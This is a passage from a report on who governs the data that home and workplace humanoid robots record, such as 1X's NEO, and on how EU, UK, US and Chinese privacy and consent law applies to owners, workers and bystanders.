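# Who governs the data that household and workplace robots collect

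## What robots record and how the recordings train them

A general-purpose robot can learn many tasks in ordinary surroundings, unlike a machine that engineers program for one task. The best-known examples are humanoids, which have a head, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. They use cameras, microphones, depth sensors and touch sensors to find their way and handle objects, so a humanoid that folds washing or carries boxes also records the room and the people in it. These recordings, together with the robot's movements and the commands it receives, are its deployment data. Makers use this data to train the software that runs their robots, so a recording from one kitchen can change how every other robot of the same model moves.

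No legislature has written a law specifically for the data that household and workplace robots collect. In the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China, rules made for smart-home devices, consumer contracts, connected products and workplace monitoring each cover part of it. Which rule applies depends on who bought the robot, where it works, whom it records and what the maker later does with the recording. The buyer has at least accepted the maker's terms, but a visiting friend, a child or a cleaner usually has not. A bystander is anyone the robot records who neither bought it nor agreed to its terms.

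Factories have used cameras and scanners on robots for decades. *Data protection and Physical AI*, a July 2026 guide for robot makers by the law firm CMS, identifies two changes. Robots used to work in fenced cells that only trained staff could enter, but they now share workshops, pavements and homes with people who have had no training and given no consent. The data have also changed, from a simple alarm signal to detailed images of everything and everyone near the machine.

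### How many robots are at work

Market researchers count humanoids rather than general-purpose robots, and they mostly count shipments. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to the firm's newest figures, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

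Other counts for the same half-year differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists Counterpoint's number along with 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reported a figure from another Chinese industry body that is about twice the lowest estimate. Both high figures come from industry bodies, which have a reason to count generously, so Counterpoint's is probably more reliable.

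A shipped humanoid robot may never be put to regular work. By Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. About 19% went to service and guidance, for instance in unstaffed pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 machines. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, likewise found that most were "performative rather than functional". Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, gave Bloomberg an estimate in October that Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats: makers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, and the number actually working is in the low thousands. At the end of 2026, then, tens of thousands of humanoids exist and perhaps several thousand do regular work.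 The others still matter for privacy, because a robot that entertains shoppers films them and a robot in a data production centre is there only to make recordings for training.

Robots have been slower to reach private homes. The most publicized home robot is NEO, from the Californian company 1X. In October 2025, 1X offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025). heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* covers the start of production in Hayward, California. 1X said the first year's 10,000 robots had sold out within five days, but the factory was then building robots for internal use and research. The headline of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) announces that humanoids have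 finally reached people's flats, but the summary mentions only that NEO is on sale and that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* still called the robot "upcoming". By then, some 1X employees were using detached NEO heads, with cameras and microphones, to run the devices in their own houses. As far as public reports show, 1X had not delivered NEO to private buyers by early November, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

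In workplaces, too, the plans are far larger than the fleets. GXO, a logistics company, and the robot maker Apptronik want to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over the next four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Expanded trials in live warehouses begin in 2027, and the first deployment should follow in North America late that year. The full number depends on whether the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. Nexithon Technologies, which reviewed company filings and slides, found three Digit robots, made by Agility Robotics, in GXO's present fleet. Digit has moved more than 100,000 boxes at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, since 2024, but GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company's humanoids have not yet earned a return. A robot on trial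 films a warehouse aisle just as a robot under a long contract does, so the commercial stage makes little difference to the people who work beside it.

### What the sensors pick up

*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a humanoid has to sense to work among people. It places the robot's main cameras at human head height, about 1.5 to 1.7 metres, on a neck that turns and tilts so that the robot can look sideways without turning its body. Cameras at that height see a room roughly as a standing visitor would, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner films from near the floor. The paper says a humanoid also needs fine depth measurement within about a metre, for handling objects, and a reading of its own joint positions. NEO also has touch sensing and force control in its hands (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*).

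| Source of data | What it records | What it can reveal about people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour cameras | Images from about head height | Faces, belongings, papers left on a table, who is at home |
| Depth cameras and laser scanners (LiDAR) | Distance to each surface, as a cloud of points | Body outline, height, way of walking |
| Microphones | Commands, talk and background sound | Voices, conversations, who is speaking to whom |
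| Mapping software | A floor plan built from the sensor readings | Layout of the home and how the occupants live in it |
| Touch and force sensors | Pressure on the hands and body | Physical contact with a person |
| Joint encoders | The angle of each joint over time | The movements of a worker who guides the arm by hand |

Much of this is legally personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the UK's version of it define personal data as information relating to a person who is or can be identified. Information without a name still counts if someone could work out who the person is by means they are reasonably likely to use.

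Faces and voices clearly identify people. Depth data can too, though less obviously, because a point cloud has no colour and often no recognisable face, only thousands of measured positions in space. Developers sometimes argue that a robot without a colour camera records nobody in particular. CMS rejects this argument because the points trace silhouettes and gaits, and anyone who also has the time and place can often tell whose they are. In a household of two adults and a toddler, the outline alone would be enough to tell who was recorded.

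A floor plan can be personal data even though it shows no people. Robots build one using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which software draws the map while working out the robot's position on it. The plan shows a household's private living conditions, and the robot's maker can link it to the occupant. A sufficiently detailed map would show a second bed in the study or a hospital bed in the living room.

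Data that a robot records about itself can also be data about a person. When a worker guides the robot's arm through a movement, the joint encoders record the worker's movement too. The start and finish times of each step also show the pace of whoever works next to the robot. Face recognition falls under stricter GDPR rules because it uses biometric data to identify people. Those rules generally don't apply to a robot that only detects a person's presence and brakes.

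How much data a robot must retain to be safe is a separate question. The laser scanner that guards a conventional industrial robot essentially sends a single bit, which indicates whether someone has entered the protected zone. If someone has, the machine slows or stops. The scanner produces no picture, so nobody can later find out who it was. A humanoid that works without a fence does the same job with high-resolution colour and depth images, from which its computer calculates whether it is safe to move. Product safety law requires makers to manage the risk to people nearby, so, as CMS observes, the owner of such a robot cannot switch off its perception.

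A robot can use images for safety without anyone keeping them. The sensor could report only that a person is two metres away and discard the image at once. But while a robot may need an image for only a fraction of a second to operate safely, the same image may be useful for training for years, which gives the maker a reason to store it.

### One basket of washing, from camera to update

When an owner tells a home robot to fold a basket of washing, the robot's microphones pick up the command. Its cameras film the basket, the table and anyone who walks past, while its touch sensors and joint encoders record each grip and movement. Makers differ in what they upload and when, but the general process is much the same.

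A computer inside the robot processes this stream first. NEO uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor, according to heise online. The control software uses the latest images, the command and the current joint positions to work out the next short movement, and repeats this until the shirt is folded. In principle, the robot can do all of this without sending the images outside the house.

For chores that NEO does not yet know, Jang and colleagues offer owners an appointment with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through the task while it learns. This is teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere sees through the robot's cameras and controls it. 1X's *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior*, from 2023, describes an earlier form, in which operators used virtual reality to look through a robot's cameras and steer it. During a session, a stranger sees the room live, and the maker gets a demonstration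 of exactly the task that the software could not do.

The system may also save a log, which is often what the maker uploads. Engineers who use the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of open-source robot software, call these logs "rosbags". They often contain complete sensor recordings. CMS calls them indispensable for finding faults but notes that they are also a comprehensive record of the place where the robot works. How much of the recorded data the maker may keep depends partly on its contract with the buyer.

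Next, people review the recordings, typically cutting them into separate tasks, describing each task in words and marking where the robot succeeded or failed. 1X wrote in 2023 that it gathers labels selectively, for situations in which its model fails, and then retrains the model on them, which can fix the failure without changing the underlying algorithm. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it affects privacy. If a company concentrates on failures, the recordings its staff watch will tend to come from rooms where something unusual was happening, such as a child pulling clothes out of the basket.

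The labelled result is a trajectory, a time-ordered record of the instruction, images and movements from one task. For the sheet, it would pair the instruction "fold the sheet" with a series of time steps, each containing the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's next movement. At thirty images a second, a three-minute task produces 5,400 images from each camera.

The maker adds the trajectory to many others, trains a new version of the model on its servers, and sends that version to every robot over the internet. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into four layers: sensors and motors at the bottom, then the operating software, then the models that make decisions, and at the top the cloud servers that train shared models and send out updates. After training, the maker has both the stored recording and a model altered by it, and deleting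 the recording does not undo the change to the model.

### Why makers want recordings from real homes and workplaces

The method behind this loop is imitation learning: the model learns a task from examples of someone doing it, and no engineer writes out the steps. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the model so that at each moment it gives a high probability to the action that the human demonstrator took. If *o* stands for what the sensors recorded at a moment *t*, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the demonstrator's action, training looks for the settings *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

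L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, ℓ)

Here π_θ is the model, and π_θ(a_t | o_t, ℓ) is the probability it assigns to the demonstrator's action. The sum runs over every moment of every trajectory. The observation *o* includes the whole camera image, and nothing in the formula separates the sheet from the person standing behind it. That person is part of the training example unless the maker blurs or crops the image beforehand.

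Most current work applies this to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Many start from a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a sheet and parse a request before it learns to control a robot. The robot trajectories then teach it which movements go with which images and words. CMS gives the example of Northstar, a humanoid from the start-up UMA, which learns new tasks by observing a human. The firm argues that the most important component of such a machine is the camera rather than the gripper.

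Makers record many demonstrations in laboratories, but laboratories lack the variety of homes and offices, which are untidy and change from day to day. 1X described a customer's site where construction work kept moving the obstacles that its patrol robots had to avoid. The company's strategy was to collect data from a wide range of situations so that the robots would cope with new ones. Liu and colleagues add that many current methods for handling objects often fail when the camera sees a scene from an angle missing from the training data. Errors also build up, because a robot that places its hand slightly wrong ends up in a position that no skilled demonstrator was ever in, and so has no example to follow. Recordings of real failures, and of operators recovering from them, supply the missing examples.

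1X ranked the quality of training data above its quantity, and both above algorithms. In its example, a demonstration that opens a door in two seconds is much easier to learn from than one that takes twenty, because the extra movements act as noise. By that reasoning, a modest number of clean demonstrations may be more useful than months of indiscriminate filming in someone's kitchen.

1X also trains its NEO robot on data that doesn't come from customers. NEO learns some skills in simulation on Nvidia's Isaac platform, and early NEOs collect data around employees while carrying parts in 1X's factory. In January 2026, 1X announced a "world model" that draws on video from the internet (1X, 2026). Given a request, it generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second model converts that video into movements. The company showed NEO attempting tasks it had no prior examples of, such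 as ironing a shirt.

This weakens the case for recording homes less than it first seems to, because 1X still tunes the video model on robot data. The company also says the new system lets NEO collect its own data in place of human operators, which would make the robot's ordinary work a source of training material. These promotional announcements are weak evidence of how well the system works, but they plainly show that 1X wants its robots to keep learning after they are sold. It is still unclear how much home footage a maker needs for that. The amount matters legally because one of the main grounds for using the footage without permission covers only necessary uses.

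### Who answers for a recording

Under European data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are used, and is therefore responsible for that use. A warehouse company that runs robots to move its own goods is typically the controller.

A processor handles personal data only on a controller's behalf. A robot maker is a processor if it stores the warehouse's recordings only to keep the fleet running. CMS explains that if the maker then trains its own models on those recordings, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

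In a home, by contrast, the private buyer is normally not a controller, because the GDPR's household exemption excludes purely personal or household activity. The maker therefore has no controller to act for as a processor, and is usually the controller from the start for any data that reaches its cloud.

Consent is a person's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a particular use of their data. They may withdraw it later. A company can ask the buyer for consent during the robot's set-up, but it can hardly get consent from everyone who enters the home or workplace.

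When the people recorded have no contract with the company, the main alternative to consent is legitimate interests. This ground permits a use that is necessary for the company's interests if the interests of the people recorded do not outweigh them. Robot designs that process data on the device, remove identifying details early or store data only briefly count in the company's favour.

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. For example, a robot's camera films a fitted sheet so that the robot can fold it. If the maker also uses the footage to train its next model, that is a secondary use, and the owner does not permit it merely by asking the robot to fold the laundry.

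## What the buyer of a home robot agrees to

What an owner permits depends on the documents the maker presents at the sale and the settings it offers afterwards. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X, has been open about wanting recordings from customers who buy the company's NEO robot, but the terms they accept when ordering it do not mention those recordings.

### The documents behind a NEO order

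A customer reserves a NEO by paying a $200 deposit and accepting 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025). The reservation secures only a place on a waiting list. When a robot becomes available, 1X sends an invitation, and the customer then has fourteen days to cancel and get the deposit back. To go ahead, the customer must pay the rest of the price, or the first subscription fee, and accept the Terms of Sale, a separate document that 1X presents at that point.

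Customers who accept the pre-order terms also declare that they "have read and consent to the Privacy Policy". 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated one day before the terms, is about the company's website. It lists customers' contact and payment details, their messages, browsing data from cookies and job applicants' CVs. It does not mention the robot's cameras or microphones, remote operators or the training of models, and its passage on improving services covers only how people use the website. 1X also writes that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which is plausible for the website but unlikely to be true of a robot that moves around a family home.

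A customer who consents to this policy has therefore agreed to cookies and card payments, but not to anything the robot records at home. In 1X's defence, it has no recordings to explain at the pre-order stage because no robot is in the house yet, but it will need to explain what the robot records by the time it arrives. Neither the Terms of Sale nor a privacy notice for the robot itself appears to be public, although 1X's product page, *NEO*, was still inviting deposits in November 2026.

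At the launch, Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that early buyers would have to accept a "contract" allowing employees in virtual-reality headsets to see inside their homes, and The Jerusalem Post reported the same requirement for people who pre-ordered. The pre-order terms contain no such clause. If 1X puts one in the Terms of Sale, customers may not see the exact wording until they have spent months on the waiting list, and they would then have at most fourteen days to get their deposit back.

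The pre-order terms also give customers little help in enforcing what 1X has promised elsewhere. One clause makes the terms and the privacy policy the entire agreement on their subject, replacing any other, written or oral. Another describes 1X's product information as a general illustration and not a warranty. A third limits the company's liability to the deposit. Because the terms cover the pre-order, a court might well decide that these clauses do not govern the robot once it is in use. Customers would still be safer if the contract itself included the privacy promises.

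### Promises outside the contract

1X has made its promises about NEO's cameras in its FAQ and in interviews. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the FAQ, in which 1X says it uses data from "real world tasks" to build NEO's basic abilities but does not sell the data or use them to profile the owner. 1X also says that owners "can always opt out".

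Børnich makes data sharing sound less optional. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), he described buying the robot as accepting a "social contract", because 1X cannot improve the product without customers' data. The two statements are compatible if 1X expects most owners to leave the setting alone, since an opt-out gives the company data from everyone who doesn't change it.

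| 1X's promise | What the owner gains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each remote session | No operator can take over without permission, and the owner can end the session | Whether 1X keeps a recording of the session |
| Time windows in the app | Operators can connect only at hours the owner chooses | Who else is at home at that hour |
| Ear rings that change colour | People in the room can see that an operator is connected | Whether a visitor knows what the colour means |
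| Blurring of people | The operator sees a blurred figure | Whether the stored copy is blurred too |
| No-go zones | Operators cannot send the robot into those rooms | Whether the robot films there when it works alone |
| Opt-out from training | The owner can stop contributing | What happens to recordings 1X has already used |

Most of these controls limit what an operator sees live but do much less to limit what 1X keeps. For example, an owner could bar operators from the bedroom, and the robot could still film the room while making the bed by itself.

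According to AI News, 1X also promised that NEO works locally by default, and that the limited sensor data it sends to the company's servers to carry out a request "isn't stored". 1X does use "real world tasks" for training, which requires storing recordings of them, so this promise must cover different data. An owner would need to know which recordings it covers.

Owners may also find it hard to manage without remote help. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks by itself in the Wall Street Journal's trial, and complicated jobs such as cleaning a bathroom required a 1X employee with access to the robot's cameras.

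The product page lists a 5G connection alongside Wi-Fi, so switching off the home router may not take the robot offline. A feature called Memory retains information to personalise the owner's experience. 1X does not say on the page how long the robot retains this information or whether the company can read it.

### What other makers put in writing

Weave Robotics, a San Francisco company, sells Isaac 1, a wheeled robot for laundry and tidying, for $7,999 or $449 a month. It planned its first shipments for autumn 2026 and described the robot's cameras in a privacy policy before delivering any. Fox News reported that the policy covers video of the robot's tasks, the objects in view and people nearby. Weave also discloses that its staff may view this material remotely. Weave is much more candid in its policy than 1X is, but a buyer would still have to ask how long Weave keeps the video and whether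 owners can refuse its use in training.

Weave was more specific about Isaac 0, its earlier, stationary laundry folder. According to New Atlas, the company said that its remote specialists could see the head and wrist camera feeds and diagnostic information, and that it collected no sound. Not collecting sound is a stronger protection than promising to handle it carefully, because a conversation that the robot never records cannot leak or end up in a training set.

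Sunday, another American start-up, makes privacy a selling point for its robot Memo. Sunday's *Your privacy is protected* says that Memo does not need to learn through teleoperation in the buyer's home. Its training data come from people who do chores in their own homes while wearing a special glove, thousands of which Sunday has shipped. This moves much of the recording to households that have signed up for it. But the promise is narrower than its heading suggests, because it does not rule out Memo sending Sunday video of its failures. Memo was not yet on sale, and Sunday planned a test programme for late 2026.

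Makers of older home robots vary in how well they ask for consent. Amazon says that Astro, its small wheeled robot, signals when it is sending audio to the cloud, and that owners can review and delete voice recordings and turn off the microphones, cameras and sensors. The maker of temi, a robot with a screen on a wheeled stand, gives owners less choice. As of April 2024, temi's *Privacy Policy* was part of a binding agreement and required anyone who remained opposed to the company's practices to stop using its services, so owners had to accept all of those practices or do without the robot.

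### Who answers for recordings made at home

The GDPR's household exemption normally spares the buyer of a home robot any duties under the regulation, but it does not cover the maker. The preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities.

The exemption's limits come mainly from a Czech case about a fixed camera. František Ryneš installed the camera on his house after several attacks on the home. It filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The footage was recorded on a loop to a hard disk, and nobody watched it live. When someone broke a window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained that the filming was unlawful. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that running a camera that covers even part of a public space is not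 a purely household activity. The court added that the law might still permit such filming, since protecting one's home and family can be a legitimate interest.

The household exemption covers a robot that stays indoors. A robot that takes out the bins films the pavement and perhaps the neighbour's door, so its owner could become a data controller, with a duty to inform the people it films. The court in Ryneš did not settle how much filming is enough to make an owner a controller. Ryneš's camera filmed the same footpath day and night, whereas a robot might film the street for twenty seconds while collecting a parcel. But the court read the exemption narrowly, so an owner who lets the robot store video of the street should not rely on it.

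Using a robot to help run a guest house or a childminding business at home is not a purely household activity, so the household exemption doesn't cover it. It might also breach the owner's contract, since 1X's pre-order terms restrict NEO to "personal, domestic use". A private person can also lose the exemption by posting a robot's video of a party on a public website, because the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal data to an indefinite number of people is not a household activity.

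These European rules will matter for NEO from 2027, when, according to Ynetnews, 1X plans its first deliveries to Europe and Asia. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods to people in it, so 1X's head office in California does not exempt it.

### Consent under European law

As a controller, the maker needs a legal basis for each use of the recordings, but that basis does not always have to be consent. If an owner asks the robot to find a red jumper and the robot has to send an image to a server, the maker can rely on its contract with the owner. The contract is a legal basis only for uses that are objectively necessary to deliver the service. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has advised that improving a service or developing new functions is generally not necessary in this sense.

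If the maker relies on consent to use data for training, the GDPR requires it to ask in plain language and separately from other matters. The owner must actively agree, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The maker must be able to prove that the owner agreed, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Regulators and courts must also look closely at whether the company made its service depend on consent to data use that the service does not need.

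The Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in *Orange Romania* (2020). A mobile phone company's contracts included a clause that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents, and its sales staff could tick the box for that clause before the customer signed. The court held that such a contract does not prove valid consent if the company ticked the box, or if the wording could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree to get the service. By the same reasoning, a robot buyer's signature under ten pages of sale terms would be weak evidence that the buyer agreed to the use of their data for training.

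A separate rule applies before the recording leaves the robot. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires a company to get the user's consent before storing information on the user's "terminal equipment" or accessing information stored there. Terminal equipment means a device connected to a public communications network. Consent is not needed for access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or for access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations contain the same basic rule, with some further exceptions.

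The data protection board's guidance on Article 5(3), completed in 2024, treats connected household devices as terminal equipment and covers information from their sensors. A NEO with its own 5G connection fits that description. Suppose the robot folds a sheet and then uploads the video so that 1X can train a model. The upload is hard to describe as strictly necessary for folding the sheet, which is all the owner asked for. 1X would need the owner's consent to take the video off the robot, even if it had another legal basis under the GDPR for using it afterwards.

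Under the GDPR alone, a company can argue that training on owners' data serves its legitimate interests and offer them a right to object. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no legitimate-interests ground. It also protects information that is not personal data, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019), so a maker cannot avoid it by arguing that a floor plan identifies nobody. The guidance on Article 5(3) does not bind the courts, however, and its application to a humanoid remains largely untested. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the rule into the GDPR for personal data and adding exceptions.

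### Promises and opt-outs in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires a robot maker to obtain consent. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, acts against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

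This makes 1X's informal promises more important than its contract suggests. The FTC can treat a statement in an advertisement or an FAQ as a promise to consumers, despite the entire-agreement clause. If 1X told owners they could opt out and then trained on their recordings anyway, the agency could call that deception. But an owner could not sue under the same provision, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

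Hiding an important fact in the small print can also be deceptive. In 2009, the FTC brought a case against a subsidiary of the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The company disclosed only deep in a long licence agreement that the software also collected the contents of shopping baskets and online bank statements. The FTC alleged that this disclosure was inadequate, and the company settled. A robot maker that advertised help with the laundry but mentioned remote viewing only in the small print would run a similar risk.

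The FTC went further with Vizio, a television maker, in 2017. Vizio's sets recorded what people watched, second by second, through a vaguely named feature, "Smart Interactivity", that the company had switched on by default. The agency alleged that the tracking was unfair as well as deceptive, and Vizio agreed in the settlement to obtain viewers' express consent. Settlements do not set precedents as judgments do, but if the FTC considers television viewing sensitive enough to require opt-in consent, it could easily take the same view of video from a bedroom.

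TechRadar counted twenty states with data privacy laws in April 2025. Most let residents opt out of the sale of their data, targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling. A maker that keeps the recordings and trains its own robots on them does none of these, so the standard opt-outs do not apply. 1X's opt-out therefore gives most American owners a choice that state law does not clearly guarantee. Many states do require consent for sensitive data, including biometric data that a company uses to identify people. Illinois has a stricter biometric law, and TechRadar reports that Sony could not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognised faces, there.

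Some makers may also be too small for these laws. Virginia's covers companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or of 25,000 if more than half their revenue comes from selling data. A company with 10,000 robots across the country might not reach either figure, unless visitors to its website count. California's law also covers companies with revenue above about $27 million, which 1X would pass after selling roughly 1,350 NEOs at $20,000 each. The company would then have to give notice, at or before collection, of the categories of data it collects, which expressly include audio and visual information. 1X's website policy would not meet that requirement for a working NEO.

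### What prospective buyers expect

There is little evidence on what buyers understand. In late 2025, TechRadar asked its nearly half a million WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their homes, and 870 people answered. 409 (47%) were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 340 (39%) called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy. Another 73 (8%) had always dreamed of such a robot, and 48 (6%) were happy to let it train in their home.

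The respondents chose to take part and were fewer than one in 500 of the followers, so these percentages do not describe the public. The answers also mixed two questions, since someone could want the robot but object to the training. Still, only a small minority of a technology site's audience picked the answer closest to Børnich's social contract, so a company that assumes every buyer has accepted that contract is probably wrong about many of them.

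Kathleen McGee, a lawyer who once ran the New York attorney general's internet bureau, told TechRadar that the data home robots collect ranges from where people keep their dish soap to live video of their children. She advised buyers to find out how the company uses and shares their data and what rights they have to delete it. The privacy policy that came with the NEO pre-order did not explain any of this.

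### Bundled terms, opt-outs and opt-ins

Makers mainly get permission to train on the data their robots collect by including it in the terms of sale, turning training on by default and letting owners refuse, or leaving it off until an owner agrees. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which has its own consent rules, is also relevant because many makers are Chinese.

| How the maker asks | EU and UK | United States | China |
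|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled into the terms of sale | Almost certainly not valid consent | No general ban, but deceptive if the maker hides important facts | The maker may not refuse service over data it does not need |
| Opt-out | Not consent, so the upload from the robot remains a problem | Usually lawful if the maker explains it clearly and honours refusals | Not consent |
| Opt-in | Valid if separate, informed and easy to withdraw | Lawful, and more than most state laws require | Valid if voluntary, explicit and informed |

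Børnich's social contract is essentially the argument that bundling is fair because a learning robot is the product, and a buyer who dislikes that can choose another one. This has some force in the United States, where a company can generally set its own terms if it is honest about them. But where the laws of California, Colorado and Connecticut require consent, agreeing to broad terms of use does not count. In Europe, the argument fails if the robot can fold a shirt without its maker keeping the video. 1X offers an opt-out and evidently expects to serve owners who use it, which suggests that the robot can.

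Under an opt-out, some owners leave training switched on because they approve of it and others because they never found the setting, and makers can't easily tell the two groups apart. An opt-in avoids this confusion but yields less data, and probably less varied data, because the households that agree may differ from those that don't. Makers could make up some of the loss by paying owners, for example with a discount for sharing recordings. Such a discount could be compatible with free consent, provided that the full price was not so high that nobody could realistically choose it.

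1X's approval step for remote sessions comes close to a proper opt-in, because the owner actively approves each session and can end it. But agreeing to let someone help with the laundry tonight is different from agreeing to let the company keep the recording for years. Under the GDPR, 1X would need to ask about the two separately, for instance with a second button for keeping the recording, which owners could decline and still have the session. Even then, only the owner would have agreed, and not a partner or guest in the same room.

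### When the terms change after purchase

A home robot may last for years, and its maker can send it new software at any time. Under its privacy policy, 1X announces important changes to the policy by updating the date and posting the new text on its website, unless the law requires another form of notice. An owner who never visits the page would miss changes announced only there.

In Europe, consent covers only the purposes that the company explained when it asked, so a maker that wants to use the data for a new purpose has to ask again. If it relies on another legal basis, it must still tell people before it uses their data for the new purpose. Under EU consumer law, a contract term may also be unfair if it lets the seller change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. Chinese law requires new consent when a company changes why or how it processes personal data, or what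 type of data it processes.

American law protects the recordings a robot has already made better than those it will make later. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to the old data was unfair. It made a similar allegation in 2023 against Vitagene, a genetic testing company. In February 2024, its staff warned that quietly changing terms to use customers' data for AI could be unfair or deceptive.

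Contract law also gives customers some protection against changes to terms made without notice. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company had posted new terms on its website without notifying an existing customer. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. California law governs 1X's pre-order terms, so a customer could make the same argument if 1X changed them without notice.

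If a maker gives clear notice and applies the new terms only to future recordings, an American owner has few legal grounds left to object. A NEO subscriber could cancel after any minimum term. Someone who had paid $20,000 to buy the robot would have to accept the terms or perhaps lose the functions that depend on 1X's servers, and refusing becomes harder as the household relies on the robot for more chores.

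## Guests, children and others who never agreed

The owner of a home robot can read the maker's terms and refuse them, but nobody shows them to the owner's partner, a visiting child, a carer, a cleaner or the neighbour across the landing. The robot still records these people because its camera captures everyone in view.

### Why one person's click cannot bind the others

A contract binds the people who make it, and under the GDPR an adult's consent covers only that adult's own data. A robot maker can require owners to warn visitors, and an owner who forgets may be breaking the contract, but the visitor still hasn't agreed to anything.

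CMS points out that a maker can rely on its contract with the customer only for data about that customer, so it needs another legal basis for everyone else in the household, even a partner who regularly gives the robot orders. Parents can usually decide for their own young children, but the robot's owner cannot decide for a classmate who comes to play.

Nannies, carers and cleaners often know about the robot but may feel unable to object, because the person asking for their consent also pays them. European regulators rarely accept consent as freely given in that situation. An owner who uses the recordings to check on a nanny's work may also lose the household exemption, because supervising an employee is arguably not a purely household activity.

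Microphones are the main risk to neighbours because they can pick up people outside the cameras' view. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court found that a man had broken data protection law by using doorbell and security cameras, partly because they could capture conversations well beyond his property. A robot on a balcony or beside an open window raises the same problem.

### How a maker can record people without asking them

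CMS considers legitimate interests the only viable legal basis in Europe for collecting data about people whom a robot merely encounters. The maker's interest might be to move the robot through a room without hurting anyone. This is weighed against the interests of the people recorded, and the GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests.

The maker can usually rely on this ground while the robot is working, because a robot that cannot see a guest might knock her over. Keeping the images once the guest is out of the robot's path is much harder to justify.

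CMS rejects the argument that safety law obliges makers to film, because the law requires them to control risks but lets them choose how, for instance with a fence or with sensors. The safety duty does count in the maker's favour when the competing interests are weighed. CMS says the GDPR's ground for protecting someone's life allows a care robot that finds a fallen, unresponsive person to send an image and the location to the emergency services, but does not justify filming the person continuously beforehand.

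Anyone recorded on the basis of legitimate interests can object, and the maker must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right is hard for a guest to use, because the robot would have to recognise her, perhaps by her face, to leave her out of its stored recordings, and would then be processing more sensitive data about her than before. The simplest solution is for the host to switch the robot off during the visit.

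The maker must also tell people who it is, why it is recording them, how long it keeps the data and what rights they have. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held that a Stockholm transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras had to inform passengers at the time of filming, though it could put the essentials on a sign and the details elsewhere. A robot's camera moves around much as a body camera does. CMS suggests symbols on the robot's body, a light that shows when it is recording and a QR code that links to the full notice.

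China's Personal Information Protection Law has no legitimate-interests ground for processing personal data, so a robot maker that wants to keep footage of a dinner party in China would generally need the guests' consent. For data about a child under 14, the law requires a parent's consent.

### The dashcam ruling

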